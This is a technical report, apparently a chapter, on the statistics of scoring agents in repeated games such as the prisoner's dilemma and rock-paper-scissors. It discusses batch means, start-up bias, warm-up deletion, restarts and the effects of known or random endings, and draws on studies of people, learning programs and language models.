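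| Rounds per batch | Number of batches | Average estimate of v | Margin the tester would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,300 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 730 | 7.3 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 146 | 15.4 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 73 | 17.2 | 0.10 |
| 730 | 10 | 18.7 | 0.10 |

With batches of one round, the method reduces to the formula for independent rounds. As the batch length b grows, the shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/b. *Gaussian Approximation and Output Analysis for High-Dimensional MCMC* (2024) reports the same rate for the method in general.

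Very long batches make the estimate of v noisy, because few of them fit into the run. With only 10 batches, the estimate is about right on average but typically off by almost half in any one run. *Multivariate Output Analysis for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2015) reports the same trade-off in simulations, where large batches gave less bias and more scatter.

Flegal and colleagues suggest the square root of T as a convenient batch length, which is 85 rounds for a run of 7,300. According to *Implementing MCMC* (2024), the length that minimizes the mean squared error is proportional to the cube root of T, with a multiplier that depends on the autocorrelation. For the switching pair the multiplier is about 4.5, which gives 87 rounds. The two rules nearly agree at this run length, but at a million rounds the cube-root rule gives about 450 and the square-root rule gives 1,000. The tester doesn't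 know the multiplier, but Liu, Vats and Flegal (2018), in *Batch size selection for variance estimators in MCMC*, propose a method for estimating it from the run itself, which outperformed the usual rules in their examples.

None of these rules can correct for a run that is too short. In 100 rounds, the switching pair changes state only about five times. With ten batches of ten rounds, the estimate of v averages about 6, so the tester reports a standard error roughly 40 percent too small.

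The tester can also keep adding rounds until the estimated margin is small enough. Flegal and colleagues advise against checking too early, because a poor early estimate of v can end the run prematurely. For example, the switching pair doesn't switch in the first 20 rounds in 38 percent of runs, so every batch has the same average and the estimated margin is zero. In their test, Flegal and colleagues required at least 400 steps and lengthened the run by 10 percent after each failed check. With a target margin of 0.04, 96 percent of 1,000 repetitions came within the target for the harder of two quantities.

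Calculating a standard error is easy, but researchers often leave it out. In the 2006 issues of three leading statistics journals, Flegal and colleagues found 39 papers that used Markov chain simulation, and only three of them directly addressed the error in their averages.

### A rock-paper-scissors benchmark

In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) test agents on a much larger scale. Each round of rock-paper-scissors scores 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. A player who picks each move with equal probability has a long-run score of zero against any opponent and a σ of 0.82.

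The benchmark consists of 43 programs from contests that the computer scientist Darse Billings ran around 2000. Contestants wrote 25 of them, and the other 18 are mostly simple "seed" programs, such as one that always plays rock and one that follows the digits of pi. The strongest programs predict the opponent in several ways and follow whichever has worked best so far. A run lasts 1,000 rounds. Each program sees every earlier move in the run but doesn't know which program it is facing. Every pair plays 1,000 runs, or a million rounds.

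Lanctot and colleagues report the total payoff per run, so a result of 10 means an average of 0.01 per round. A random player's total for one run has a standard error of 26 points. Averaging over 1,000 runs against one opponent reduces this to 0.8, and averaging over all 43 opponents reduces it to 0.12. The benchmark's random program averaged 0.23 points per run, just inside the 95 percent margin around its true value of zero. Averaging over more runs does not remove start-up bias, because every run includes the rounds a program spends learning about its opponent.

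#### Why the average return is not enough

Greenberg, the strongest program, loses no more than 3.65 points per run to any of the others, and Iocainebot, the runner-up, loses no more than 5.01. So when these two play each other, neither can be winning by much more than 0.005 points per round. A random player's long-run score against Greenberg is zero. A tester who used Greenberg as the only opponent would therefore find that Iocainebot and the random player scored almost the same. Getting a margin of error of 0.005 would take about 100,000 rounds, and the extra precision would not help the tester compare their skill, because their long-run scores are nearly equal.

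The difference appears against weaker opponents. Averaged over all 43 programs, Greenberg scores 288 points per run and Iocainebot 255, while the random program scores almost nothing. Before the first contest, Billings (1999) warned contestants in *RoShamBo Programming Competition* that a random entry was "guaranteed to finish in the middle of the pack". RPSContest's *Frequently Asked Questions* reports the same pattern in a later public contest with 1,000-round matches, where random strategies win about half of their matches and the top entries win 80 to 90 percent.

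Averaging over many opponents can still hide a weakness. The program that follows the digits of pi earns 4.5 points per run on average, close to the random program's result, but it loses 81 points per run to the opponent that does best against it. Lanctot and colleagues therefore also measure exploitability, the average amount an agent loses per run to whichever of the 43 programs does best against it. They subtract this from the average return to get a single score.

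Sampling noise also tends to inflate estimates of exploitability. The true value for a random player is zero, but the largest of 43 noisy results will usually be positive. With 1,000 runs per opponent, chance alone would produce about 1.8, and the benchmark's random program scored 1.2. In a separate test that averaged results over only the latest 50 evaluations, a uniformly random player scored 9.3, which Lanctot and colleagues attribute partly to taking a maximum over noisy estimates. If each evaluation was a single run, chance would produce about 8.

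One program in the benchmark was trained by Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each move from experience, and remembered the last ten rounds. Its average return was −0.5 and its exploitability was 8.6, so its combined score is −9.1, although the 2023 paper prints it as 8.10. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected figure and notes that it is lower than the random program's score of −1.0. But that score came from 1,000 runs per opponent. In the test with less averaging, the random player scored −9.3, so the learner's low score may be entirely due to noise.

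### What later work has added

Hennes and colleagues use the same 43 opponents and the same run length to test language models in two ways. In one, a model writes a complete program, which then plays without further help. In the other, a model predicts the opponent's next move in every round, so each run takes 1,000 calls to the model. The number of calls helps to explain why they averaged only 16 runs per opponent for models tested this second way. Lanctot and colleagues had used 10 for theirs.

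With 16 runs, results against the random program have a standard error of about 6.5 points. Four sizes of the model Gemma 3 scored 6.4, 7.4, 5.3 and −9.3 against it. The true value is zero in each case, so these differences come only from sampling error and can't be used to rank the models.

Other differences are harder to interpret. Against a program called Inocencio, three sizes of the model Chinchilla scored 338, 793 and 382 in the 2023 tests. If rounds were independent, the standard error over 10 runs could be no more than 10 points, so differences this large could not be due to chance. They may reflect real differences between the models. But if a model sometimes finds a winning pattern early and keeps exploiting it for the rest of the run, payoffs within a run are strongly dependent and the true standard error is much larger. The spread of the 10 totals would help show which explanation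 is right, but the published table gives only their average.

For the programs that language models wrote, Hennes and colleagues report a spread based on three or five repetitions of the whole writing process. They conclude that AlphaEvolve, the most elaborate writing method, is the best at producing programs that are hard to exploit, but its exploitability of 25 ± 20 overlaps with the 38 ± 11 of a simpler method. If most of the spread comes from differences between the programs that each method produced, playing more rounds would do little to separate the methods, and the tester would need to have each method write more programs.

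Many tests of language models are still far smaller. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), six models play rock-paper-scissors against one another for 50 rounds, with three repetitions per pairing. If the rounds were independent and the models played at random, the 150 rounds per pairing would give a margin of 0.13 per round, or 130 points on the benchmark's scale. That many rounds is enough to detect a player who always picks rock, but too few to distinguish most good players from random ones against a strong opponent.

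All of these counts assume that the opponent's rule stays the same. Lyu and Xu (2026), in *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*, calculate what happens when it may not. In their set-up, a player tries out a strategy in practice games and wants to be confident that its chance of winning the next game is at least some target q. Suppose the strategy starts with a winning chance that exceeds the target by Δ, and the player accepts a probability ε of making the wrong choice. Against an opponent known never to change, the number of practice games needed is proportional to

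q(1 − q) / Δ² × log(1/ε).

The first factor is the usual ratio of a variance to a squared margin, since q(1 − q) is the variance of a game that the player wins with probability q. If the opponent may adapt, 1/ε replaces log(1/ε). Reducing the accepted risk from 5 percent to 1 percent then takes five times as many games, instead of about one and a half times as many against a fixed opponent. The player needs the extra games even if the opponent never adapts, because the practice games alone can't rule out a change just before the next game.

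## Should early rounds count, and is one long run better than many short ones?

A tester can play 10,000 rounds as one run or as a thousand runs of ten. If payoffs are independent and every round has the same payoff distribution, the choice makes no difference, because the standard error depends only on the total number of rounds. But the first rounds of a repeated game often differ from later ones, and every new run starts again at round 1.

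### Two tit-for-tat players who sometimes slip

Suppose two tit-for-tat players meet in the prisoner's dilemma, and from the second round on each makes the wrong move with probability 0.01, so a mistake happens about every 50 rounds. They start by cooperating and earn 3 each per round. The first mistake starts the alternating pattern described earlier, in which the players take turns defecting and average 2.5. The next mistake is equally likely to return them to mutual cooperation or lead them to mutual defection, which earns them 1 each. Over a long run the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half alternating, so the long-run score is 0.25 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 2.25.

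To see how fast the average gets there, follow a single move back in time. It copies the opponent's previous move, which copied the player's own move before that, and so on to round 1. The player cooperates t rounds after the start if the number of slips along this chain is even. The probability of that is p = (1 + u)/2, where u = 0.98^t and 0.98 is 1 minus twice the chance of a slip. The two players' moves in any one round go back along separate chains, so they are independent, and the expected payoff is

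3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 2.25 + u − u²/4.

The excess over the long-run score is therefore u − u²/4. It is 0.75 in round 1, 0.33 after 50 rounds, 0.13 after 100 and 0.02 after 200. Over an endless run the excess adds up to 43.7 points, so the average over a run of T rounds is biased upward by about 43.7/T once T reaches several hundred.

The table compares four ways to play 10,000 rounds. The typical total error is the square root of the test error, defined earlier as the squared bias plus the variance.

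| Plan | Bias | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 runs of 10 rounds | 0.70 | 0.005 | 0.70 |
| 100 runs of 100 rounds | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| 10 runs of 1,000 rounds | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 1 run of 10,000 rounds | 0.004 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The thousand short runs have the smallest standard error but the largest total error. The tester would report a score of about 2.95 with a margin of 0.01, when the true value is 2.25. Neither player slips in 83 percent of ten-round runs, so those runs average exactly 3. Increasing the number of ten-round runs to a million would shrink the margin further, but the average would still be about 2.95.

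The answer of 2.95 is right if the two players will only ever meet for ten rounds at a time. Early rounds should also count toward a discounted score, which for this pair is 2.91 at δ = 0.9. They are a problem only when the tester wants the long-run score.

### Discarding the first rounds

The usual remedy is to leave the first rounds of each run out of the average. Engineers who simulate queues and factories have the same problem, because a simulated queue typically starts empty. They call the discarded part the warm-up period.

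In a 1,000-round run between the slipping players, dropping the first 100 rounds reduces the bias from 0.044 to 0.007, and dropping the first 200 reduces it to 0.001. But dropping the first half of a ten-round run reduces the bias only from 0.70 to 0.68, because rounds 6 to 10 are hardly more typical of long-run play than rounds 1 to 5.

Dropping the early rounds increases the sampling error. Without its first 200 rounds, the average of a 1,000-round run has a standard error of 0.25 instead of 0.22. For a single run, the total error also rises from 0.22 to 0.25, so it is better to keep those rounds. For the average of a hundred such runs, dropping them halves the total error, from 0.049 to 0.025, because averaging has already made the sampling error small and most of the remaining error is bias from the early rounds.

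Welch's method, a standard way to choose how many early rounds to discard in simulation work, needs several runs. The tester averages the payoffs from round 1 across all runs, then those from round 2, and so on. The tester then smooths the resulting curve with a moving average and discards the rounds before it flattens. With 100 runs of the slipping pair and a moving average over 20 rounds, each point on the settled part of the curve has a standard error of about 0.07. The tester would easily notice the excess of 0.33 after 50 rounds, but not the excess of 0.05 after 150. The method also takes more rounds than one long run. A hundred runs of 300 rounds take 30,000 rounds, while a single run of about 20,200 rounds, with nothing discarded, gives the long-run score to within 0.1 at 95 percent confidence.

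Other methods need only one run. Under the marginal standard error rule, the tester chooses how many early rounds to drop by minimizing the variance of the remaining payoffs divided by their number. This works well when the early payoffs lie far from the later ones, but it would usually fail here. In the opening rounds, while both players cooperate, every payoff is 3, and its squared distance from the long-run score is 0.56, compared with an average of 3.69 for later payoffs. Dropping the opening rounds therefore raises the variance, so the tester keeps them.

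If the tester can choose the opening moves, discarding early rounds may be unnecessary. If a fair coin toss decides whether each slipping player opens with cooperation or defection, u is zero from the start, and even ten-round runs have no bias. This works because these players cooperate half the time in the long run. A tester usually doesn't know the long-run cooperation rate in advance.

### The case for each plan

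A single long run goes through the warm-up only once. If the tester drops the first 200 rounds of every run, one run of 10,000 rounds loses 2 percent of its payoffs, ten runs of 1,000 lose 20 percent, and fifty runs of 200 lose all of them. For the slipping pair, the standard error is 0.073 with one run, 0.079 with ten, and 0.10 with forty runs of 250 rounds.

Restarts make it easier to estimate the error. Averages from separate runs are independent, so the scatter among them gives a standard error without batch means. The estimate is rough with only a few runs, so the tester has to widen the margin. The 95 percent margin is 2.26 standard errors with ten runs and 4.30 with three, instead of the usual 1.96.

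Separate runs can also be done in parallel. If each round between two language models takes five seconds, 10,000 rounds take about 14 hours in a single run and less than an hour and a half in ten parallel runs of 1,000.

The strongest argument for restarts is that different runs may settle at different scores. With the slipping players, every sufficiently long run approaches 2.25, because slips keep moving them between all the patterns of play. Statisticians call such a process ergodic. Without slips, the pair would stay in whichever pattern its opening moves started, so one run would show only that pattern.

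### Two language models that settle differently each time

*Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes the moves from ten runs between the language models Gemini-3-flash and DeepSeek-v3.2, played in five pairs with seats swapped within each pair. The game, which the paper calls the Trust Game, is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player loses 1. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.8 (other tests in the paper vary this), and both models saw all earlier moves in the run.

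| How the run went | Number of runs | Rounds in each run | DeepSeek's first move | Gemini's average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 5 | 12, 8, 5, 2, 2 | cooperates | 2.00 |
| Near-total defection | 4 | 12, 8, 6, 5 | defects | −0.20 to 0.33 |
| Mixed | 1 | 6 | defects | 1.33 |

Each model earned 70 points over the 66 rounds, an average of 1.06 per round, but that average describes hardly any of the play. In nine of the ten runs, both models earned either 2 or 0 in the last round.

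DeepSeek's first move separates the cooperative runs from the rest. Gemini opened with cooperation in all ten runs. In the five runs where DeepSeek did too, both models cooperated in every round. In the other five, DeepSeek opened with defection, Gemini defected in round 2, and the two never cooperated in the same round. The seats don't explain the difference, since DeepSeek opened with cooperation in two of five runs in one seat and three of five in the other.

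If these patterns lasted, a single long run would give a score close to either 2 or 0. Batch means would not reveal the problem, because payoffs would hardly vary within the run. Discarding the early rounds would not help either, since the first move would still affect every later round.

The runs are too short to show that the patterns last. The longest has 12 rounds, and two of the five cooperative runs ended after two rounds. The mixed run looks less settled than the others because DeepSeek alternated between defection and cooperation until the end, although Gemini defected in every round after the first.

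Suppose, however, that half of all runs between these models settle at 2 and half at 0. The long-run scores of individual runs then have a standard deviation of 1. Estimating their average to within 0.1 takes about 384 runs, the same as the number of rounds needed for a fair random player in matching pennies. Ten runs give a margin of about 0.6, and lengthening them would not reduce it.

The trade-off between long runs and restarts can be written as a formula. Let B be the variance of the long-run scores that different runs approach, k the number of runs, T the rounds in each, and N = kT the total. Let c be the total excess from the start of a run, which is 43.7 for the slipping players, and v the variance per round after allowing for dependence, as in the previous section. If T is long enough for play to settle and the tester discards nothing, then

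expected squared error ≈ B/k + v/N + (c/T)².

The middle term depends only on the total number of rounds. If B is zero, one long run is best, because it makes the last term as small as possible. If B isn't zero, a single run leaves a typical error of at least √B however long it lasts. The best run length is then

T = (2c²N/B)^(1/3).

For example, if a pair has the slipping players' c and v but B = 1, the value the Trust Game runs suggest, the best way to divide 10,000 rounds is into about 30 runs of 340. The typical error is then 0.24, compared with about 1 for a single run and 0.7 for a thousand runs of ten rounds.

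The tester has to estimate B from the runs, and close agreement among them can mislead. If the tit-for-tat players slipped only once in 10,000 moves, 82 percent of 1,000-round runs would contain no slip and average exactly 3, even though the long-run score would still be 2.25. By restarting the game, the tester can see that different openings lead to different patterns, but will miss any pattern that takes longer to appear than the longest run.

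### Agents that learn

Start-up bias usually has the opposite sign for a learning agent, because the agent tends to score less while it is still learning. Suppose a learner earns nothing at first and approaches 0.6 per round, with the shortfall shrinking by 0.1 percent each round. The shortfall adds up to 600 points, so after 10,000 rounds the learner's average is still 0.06 too low, even though it has earned almost exactly 0.6 per round since about round 5,000. Dropping the first 5,000 rounds reduces the bias to less than 0.001.

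An early test shows how slowly agents can learn. Insa Cabrera (2011), in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, had agents move around a map of eight cells for 10,000 rounds. Two objects, Good and Evil, also moved around it in a repeating pattern of nine moves. An agent received a reward when it shared a cell with Good and a penalty when it shared one with Evil.

| Agent | How it moves | Average reward it approached |
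|---|---|---|
| Random | picks any available move with equal chance | 0 |
| Simple follower | moves to Good's cell if it is within reach | about 0.5 |
| Q-learning | learns the value of each move from its rewards | about 0.625 |
| Oracle | knows where Good and Evil will move next | about 0.83 |

All four averages fluctuated at first. The random agent's average soon settled because the agent had nothing to learn. Q-learning improved very slowly but eventually overtook the simple follower. A tester who stopped early would have ranked those two in the wrong order, and more short runs would only have made that ranking look more certain.

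That test used a single map, so Insa Cabrera repeated it on 100 random maps with three cells, 100 with six and 100 with nine. Q-learning again overtook the follower only after a long time, and took longer on larger maps. Suitable run lengths therefore depend on the game as well as the agent.

A second experiment in the thesis used much shorter runs. Twenty people and the Q-learning program each did seven exercises of 20 to 80 rounds. Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people 0.237, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the people reported that they didn't understand how the exercises worked until about halfway through the test, so their scores include a good deal of start-up bias. They also carried what they had learned from one exercise into the next, whereas a tester can restart a program from scratch.

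Insa Cabrera also warns against reading off a score too early. The thesis gives the example of two agents that both score 0.47 when the test stops, one steady and the other still swinging up and down. Insa Cabrera suggests reporting the variance alongside the score, which would distinguish the two agents, but notes that even the steady one might later start to improve.

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes tests with runs of up to 100,000 rounds, in which short randomly generated programs respond to an agent's actions with rewards. Legg and Veness sampled 10,000 programs per test for most agents, so they combined long runs with many restarts. All the learning agents scored lower in shorter runs. Their ranking stayed the same except for MC-AIXI, an agent that builds a more complex model of its surroundings. MC-AIXI came first at 100,000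 rounds but lost its lead in shorter runs, and Legg and Veness's first attempts to make it learn faster without lowering its final score failed. They say some of the more complicated agents may need even longer tests to reach their best scores.

They chose not to discount because discounting gives the least weight to later rounds, when an agent has probably learned the most. When they tried discounting, the results resembled those from shorter undiscounted runs.

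Restarts are still useful for learners, because two copies of the same learning program can learn different things. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) ran several learning programs five times each, for 100,000 rounds per run, in a game that pays +1 or −1 every round. Each of a program's five runs used a different random seed, the number that determines its chance choices. One program, PPO, averaged −0.242 per round, with a standard error of 0.008 across the five runs. If all 500,000 rounds had been independent, the standard error would have been about 0.0014. The larger error suggests that either the rounds were strongly dependent or the five copies learned different things.

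### Ten rounds compared with thirty

Run length also matters for language models, even when nobody trains them during the test. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave teams of ten copies of the same model a series of office tasks. Each task required four pieces of information, and teammates usually held most of them. An agent could ask for what it needed and send what others asked for, without penalty. The score was the number of tasks the whole team completed.

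The main test lasted 20 rounds, but Yadav and colleagues also tried 10 and 30, with five runs per model at each length. They reported totals, which tend to grow with the number of rounds, so the table converts them to tasks per round, with 95 percent margins. The last column subtracts the 10-round total from the 30-round total and divides by 20. If runs of both lengths begin the same way, this estimates the rate a tester would get by discarding the first ten rounds of a 30-round run.

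| Model | 10-round runs | 30-round runs | Implied rate after round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.7 ± 0.3 | 8.7 ± 0.2 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.6 ± 0.5 | 7.2 ± 0.7 | 7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.6 ± 0.7 | 6.3 ± 0.3 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.6 ± 0.5 | 4.1 ± 1.2 | 2.8 |
| o3-mini | 5.5 ± 0.2 | 5.2 ± 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.6 ± 0.7 | 2.6 ± 0.6 | 2.1 |
| o3 | 1.5 ± 1.0 | 2.7 ± 0.8 | 3.2 |
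| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.0 ± 0.3 | 0.4 ± 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Ideal play | 10.0 | 10.5 ± 0.1 | 10.7 |

GPT-5-mini completed 65.8 tasks in 10 rounds and 122.6 in 30, so its rate per round fell by 38 percent. Yadav and colleagues describe it as gaining from longer runs because its total rose. GPT-4.1-mini completed 10.0 tasks in 10 rounds and only 11.2 in 30.

For four of the eight models, the change between 10 and 30 rounds is larger than chance would easily explain. Gemini-2.5-Pro improved, while GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4.1-mini got worse. The apparent improvement of o3 could be due to chance. Yadav and colleagues conclude that longer runs mostly preserve the ranking of the models. The top three do stay in the same order, but lower down, o3-mini moves ahead of GPT-5-mini, and o3 moves narrowly ahead of Gemini-2.5-Flash.

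Some of the change comes from the game rather than the models. An agent that sends information also keeps a copy, so information spreads through the team and later tasks require fewer requests. Even ideal play therefore speeds up by about 5 percent. Gemini-2.5-Pro sped up by 14 percent, so the game accounts for only part of its improvement.

The prompt told every agent the current round and the total number of rounds, so a model might have played differently from the start in a 30-round run than in a 10-round run. The implied rates in the last column are therefore rough. If they are approximately right, 10-round runs underestimate the later performance of Gemini-2.5-Pro and overestimate that of GPT-5-mini, so no single correction for start-up bias would work for both.

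## Does a known or expected last round distort the score?

In the office-task test, every agent knew how many rounds there would be. A player who knows when a run will end may play differently near the end, or even from the start, than if play continued indefinitely. The long-run score describes play without an end, so the average over a run with a known end can misstate it, even if the tester measures that average precisely.

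### Reasoning back from the last round

Suppose two players know that their prisoner's dilemma will last exactly ten rounds. In round 10 nobody can respond to a defection, so each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. If both expect defection in round 10 regardless of what happens earlier, cooperating in round 9 brings no later reward, so both defect in round 9 too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to round 8 and so on back to round 1. It predicts an average score of 1 per round for any known length, even for players who would cooperate and earn 3 per round if the game had no end.

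The backward induction argument requires each player to be confident that the other will follow it all the way. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) cites a 1982 model by David Kreps and colleagues in which players lack that confidence. If a few opponents are willing to cooperate, even a player who understands the argument can do best by cooperating until almost the last round.

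The effect on the score depends on how early the players defect and whether both do. In the table, both players use tit-for-tat and would cooperate forever if the game had no last round, so each has a long-run score of 3.

| What the players do because of the ending | Average over 10 rounds | Average over 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Only player 1 defects, in the last round | 3.20 for player 1, 2.70 for player 2 | 3.02 for player 1, 2.97 for player 2 |
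| Both defect in the last two rounds | 2.60 | 2.96 |
| Both defect in the second half of the run | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Both defect throughout | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A known or expected last round can raise or lower an agent's average score. If it changes play in a fixed number of rounds, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the total number of rounds, as start-up bias does. If it changes play in a fixed share of the rounds, a longer run doesn't reduce the error.

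### People learn to defect near the end

Embrey and colleagues had students at New York University play 20 or 30 runs each, with a new partner for each run. Runs lasted either four or eight rounds, and everyone knew the length. Players got 51 points each for mutual cooperation and 39 each for mutual defection. With the harder payoffs, a player who defected alone got 87 and the other player got 5. With the easier payoffs, they got 63 and 22. The table shows the percentage of moves that were cooperative.

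| Payoffs and length | Round 1, runs 1–15 | Round 1, runs 16–30 | Last round, runs 1–15 | Last round, runs 16–30 | All rounds, runs 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder, 4 rounds | 29 | 20 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Harder, 8 rounds | 49 | 57 | 8 | 4 | 33 |
| Easier, 4 rounds | 49 | 45 | 10 | 4 | 21 |
| Easier, 8 rounds | 80 | 88 | 9 | 3 | 55 |

With the easier payoffs and eight rounds, experienced students cooperated 88 percent of the time in round 1 and 3 percent of the time in round 8. The overall rate of 55 percent describes neither the start nor the end of the run well. Embrey and colleagues also re-analysed five earlier experiments and found similar contrasts. In a ten-round experiment from 1993, first-round cooperation rose from 36 percent in people's first run to 86 percent in their last, while last-round cooperation fell from 14 percent to zero.

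The students gradually adopted what Embrey and colleagues call threshold strategies. A player using one cooperates until a chosen round, or until someone defects if that happens sooner, and defects from then on. In the easier eight-round game, the share of play that fit this pattern rose from 57 percent in the first run to 89 percent in the last. The best reply to an opponent who will start defecting in round 6 is to start in round 5, so players have a reason to keep moving their threshold earlier. Among pairs that cooperated past round 1, the most common round for cooperation to break down moved about one round earlier every ten runs.

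This process was too slow to reach round 1 during the experiment. To see where it would lead, Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and simulated 1,000 runs. By the end of the simulations of the easier eight-round game, cooperation had dropped to 20 percent in round 4 and 9 percent in round 5, but first-round cooperation could stay above 80 percent.

The known length also affected how students opened. Embrey and colleagues explain this by comparing always defecting with the grim trigger strategy, which cooperates until either player defects and then defects forever. They calculate how likely the opponent must be to play grim trigger, rather than always defect, for grim trigger to be the better choice. With this report's usual payoffs and a known length of H rounds, that probability is

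p = 1 / (2H − 3).

p is 20 percent for 4 rounds, 6 percent for 10 and 0.5 percent for 100. A longer run makes cooperation more attractive because players can gain from mutual cooperation in more rounds, while the possible loss from trusting a defector stays the same. In the experiment, p was 41 percent for both the harder game with eight rounds and the easier game with four. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between these two games, although one was twice as long. It was much lower in the harder four-round game, where p was 100 percent, and much higher in the easier eight-round game, where p was 19 percent.

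Dropping the last few rounds removes only part of the effect of a known game length, because the players also chose their opening moves with that length in mind.

### Language models respond to endings in different ways

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, report that language models also shift towards defection at the end of a game. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large in English and Vietnamese, in runs of 10 rounds. One of their games was a public goods game, in which three players each decide whether to put 10 points into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.1, 2 or 2.9 and divides it equally. Even at 2.9, a player gets back only 9.67 of the 10 points it contributes, so it always scores more in a single round by keeping them. The models knew the number of rounds, so the argument for defecting, which works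 backwards from the last round, applies here too.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found a different pattern in Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They played a ten-round public goods game in which four players each received 20 tokens per round, and each token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to every player. Some prompts gave a fixed length, some gave a continuation probability, and some gave neither. The models contributed more when the length was indefinite than when it was fixed, but they did not defect in the last round, even when the prompt identified it as the last. Their contributions stayed flat or rose over the ten rounds, whereas people's contributions in the same game fall.

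Teo concludes that the models responded to the type of game the prompt described and did not work backwards from its final round. A stated ending can therefore change the average without a visible drop at the end. Qwen 2.5 dates from 2024, so newer models may reason differently. Teo also describes a broader 2026 benchmark by Affonso, covering 25 models and 38 games, in which models did switch to defection in the last round of a finite game.

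Cooperation may also start to decline at once. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents based on Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource or choose how much to produce in a market. They modelled each agent as maximizing its own payoff plus a weight times its estimate of the other players' payoffs. From the agents' written reasoning and moves, they inferred that this weight falls in proportion to the share of rounds remaining. In a ten-round run, that share is 0.9 going into round 2 and 0.1 going into round 10, so the weight falls even if nobody deviates from cooperation.

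If that rule held at every length, the ending would affect a fixed share of the run. The average factor would be about one half in a run of ten rounds or 1,000, so extending an announced run would not bring its average score closer to the score from play without an end. Yao and colleagues built the rule to summarize their own experiments, so it is weak evidence about much longer runs, but it is a reason to test more than one announced length.

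### Hiding the length or dropping the last rounds

The simplest remedy is not to tell the players when the run will end. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* did this in a 15-round prisoner's dilemma in which models could also exchange messages. The prompt gave the current round number but no information about the run's length. Average cooperation stayed between 0.89 and 0.95 through round 15, with no sign of the collapse that people show before a known ending. Each average covers a block of rounds, so it could hide a small drop in a single round.

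The paper's first version compared this cooperation with the backward-induction prediction of mutual defection in a game known to last 15 rounds. The corrected version drops that comparison because the models didn't know the length, so mutual defection wasn't the only reasonable way to play.

A player can still expect an ending when the length is hidden. When Yao and colleagues left out the number of rounds, their agents seemed to switch at random between maximizing the current payoff and planning for the long term. This made play unstable, and the effect depended heavily on the model, though Yao and colleagues give no figures for the effect. If a model assumes a different length in each run, the runs may settle at different scores, and the tester will need more runs.

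A tester can instead announce the length and discard the final rounds. If two players cooperate until round 98 of 100 and then defect, dropping the last five rounds, or 5 percent of the data, gives an average of exactly 3. This works when knowing the length changes play only near the end, as is roughly the case for inexperienced people in long runs. It would not help with Teo's models, whose contributions depended on the stated type of ending throughout the run.

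Running two announced lengths helps distinguish these cases. If agents play the first 40 rounds the same way whether they expect 50 rounds or 100, the length probably affects only the later part. The tester can then subtract one total from the other, as with the 10-round and 30-round office tasks. For example, two players who always defect in the last two rounds earn 26 points each in a 10-round run and 56 in a 20-round run. The extra 10 rounds add 30 points, which gives the correct score of 3 per round because the end effect is the same in both totals and cancels. If agents play the early rounds differently at the two lengths, neither subtraction nor trimming will recover the long-run score.

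### Stopping at random

Economists usually address this problem by ending the game at random. If play continues with the same probability δ after every round, the expected number of remaining rounds stays constant, and players never know that a round is the last, so they have no known final round from which to use backward induction.

Random stopping removes the known last round, but the continuation probability, δ, still affects the incentive to cooperate. Mengel, Orlandi and Weidenholzer (2022), in *Match length realization and cooperation in indefinitely repeated games*, give a condition under which two grim trigger players have no reason to defect. With this report's usual payoffs, the expected length must be at least two rounds, so δ must be at least 0.5. Above that point, the earlier formula for p applies with the expected length in place of H. A random run with an expected length of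 10 rounds therefore gives the same p as a fixed run of 10 rounds, 6 percent.

It also changes what the tester measures. Round k takes place with probability δ^(k−1), so if stopping doesn't depend on the players' moves, the expected total payoff is

E[total] = r(1) + δ r(2) + δ² r(3) + … = D(δ) / (1 − δ),

where r(k) is the expected payoff in round k if the game gets that far. This is the discounted total, and dividing it by the expected number of rounds gives the discounted score.

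More runs reduce the sampling error in the discounted score but not the gap between it and the long-run score. The two slipping tit-for-tat players have a long-run score of 2.25, but their discounted score is 2.91 when the expected length is 10 rounds, 2.53 at 100 rounds and 2.29 at 1,000.

To estimate the discounted score, the tester has to divide the total payoff from all runs by the total number of rounds. Averaging the per-run averages instead gives a one-round run as much weight as a fifty-round run. For a constant defector against tit-for-tat at δ = 0.9, this method gives about 2.02 instead of the discounted score of 1.4, because a run that stops after one round has an average of 5.

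#### Run lengths vary widely

Mengel and colleagues note that the standard deviation of a random run's length is √δ / (1 − δ), which is almost as large as the expected length when δ is close to 1.

| Continuation probability | Expected rounds | Standard deviation | Median | 95 percent of runs end by round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2 | 9 |
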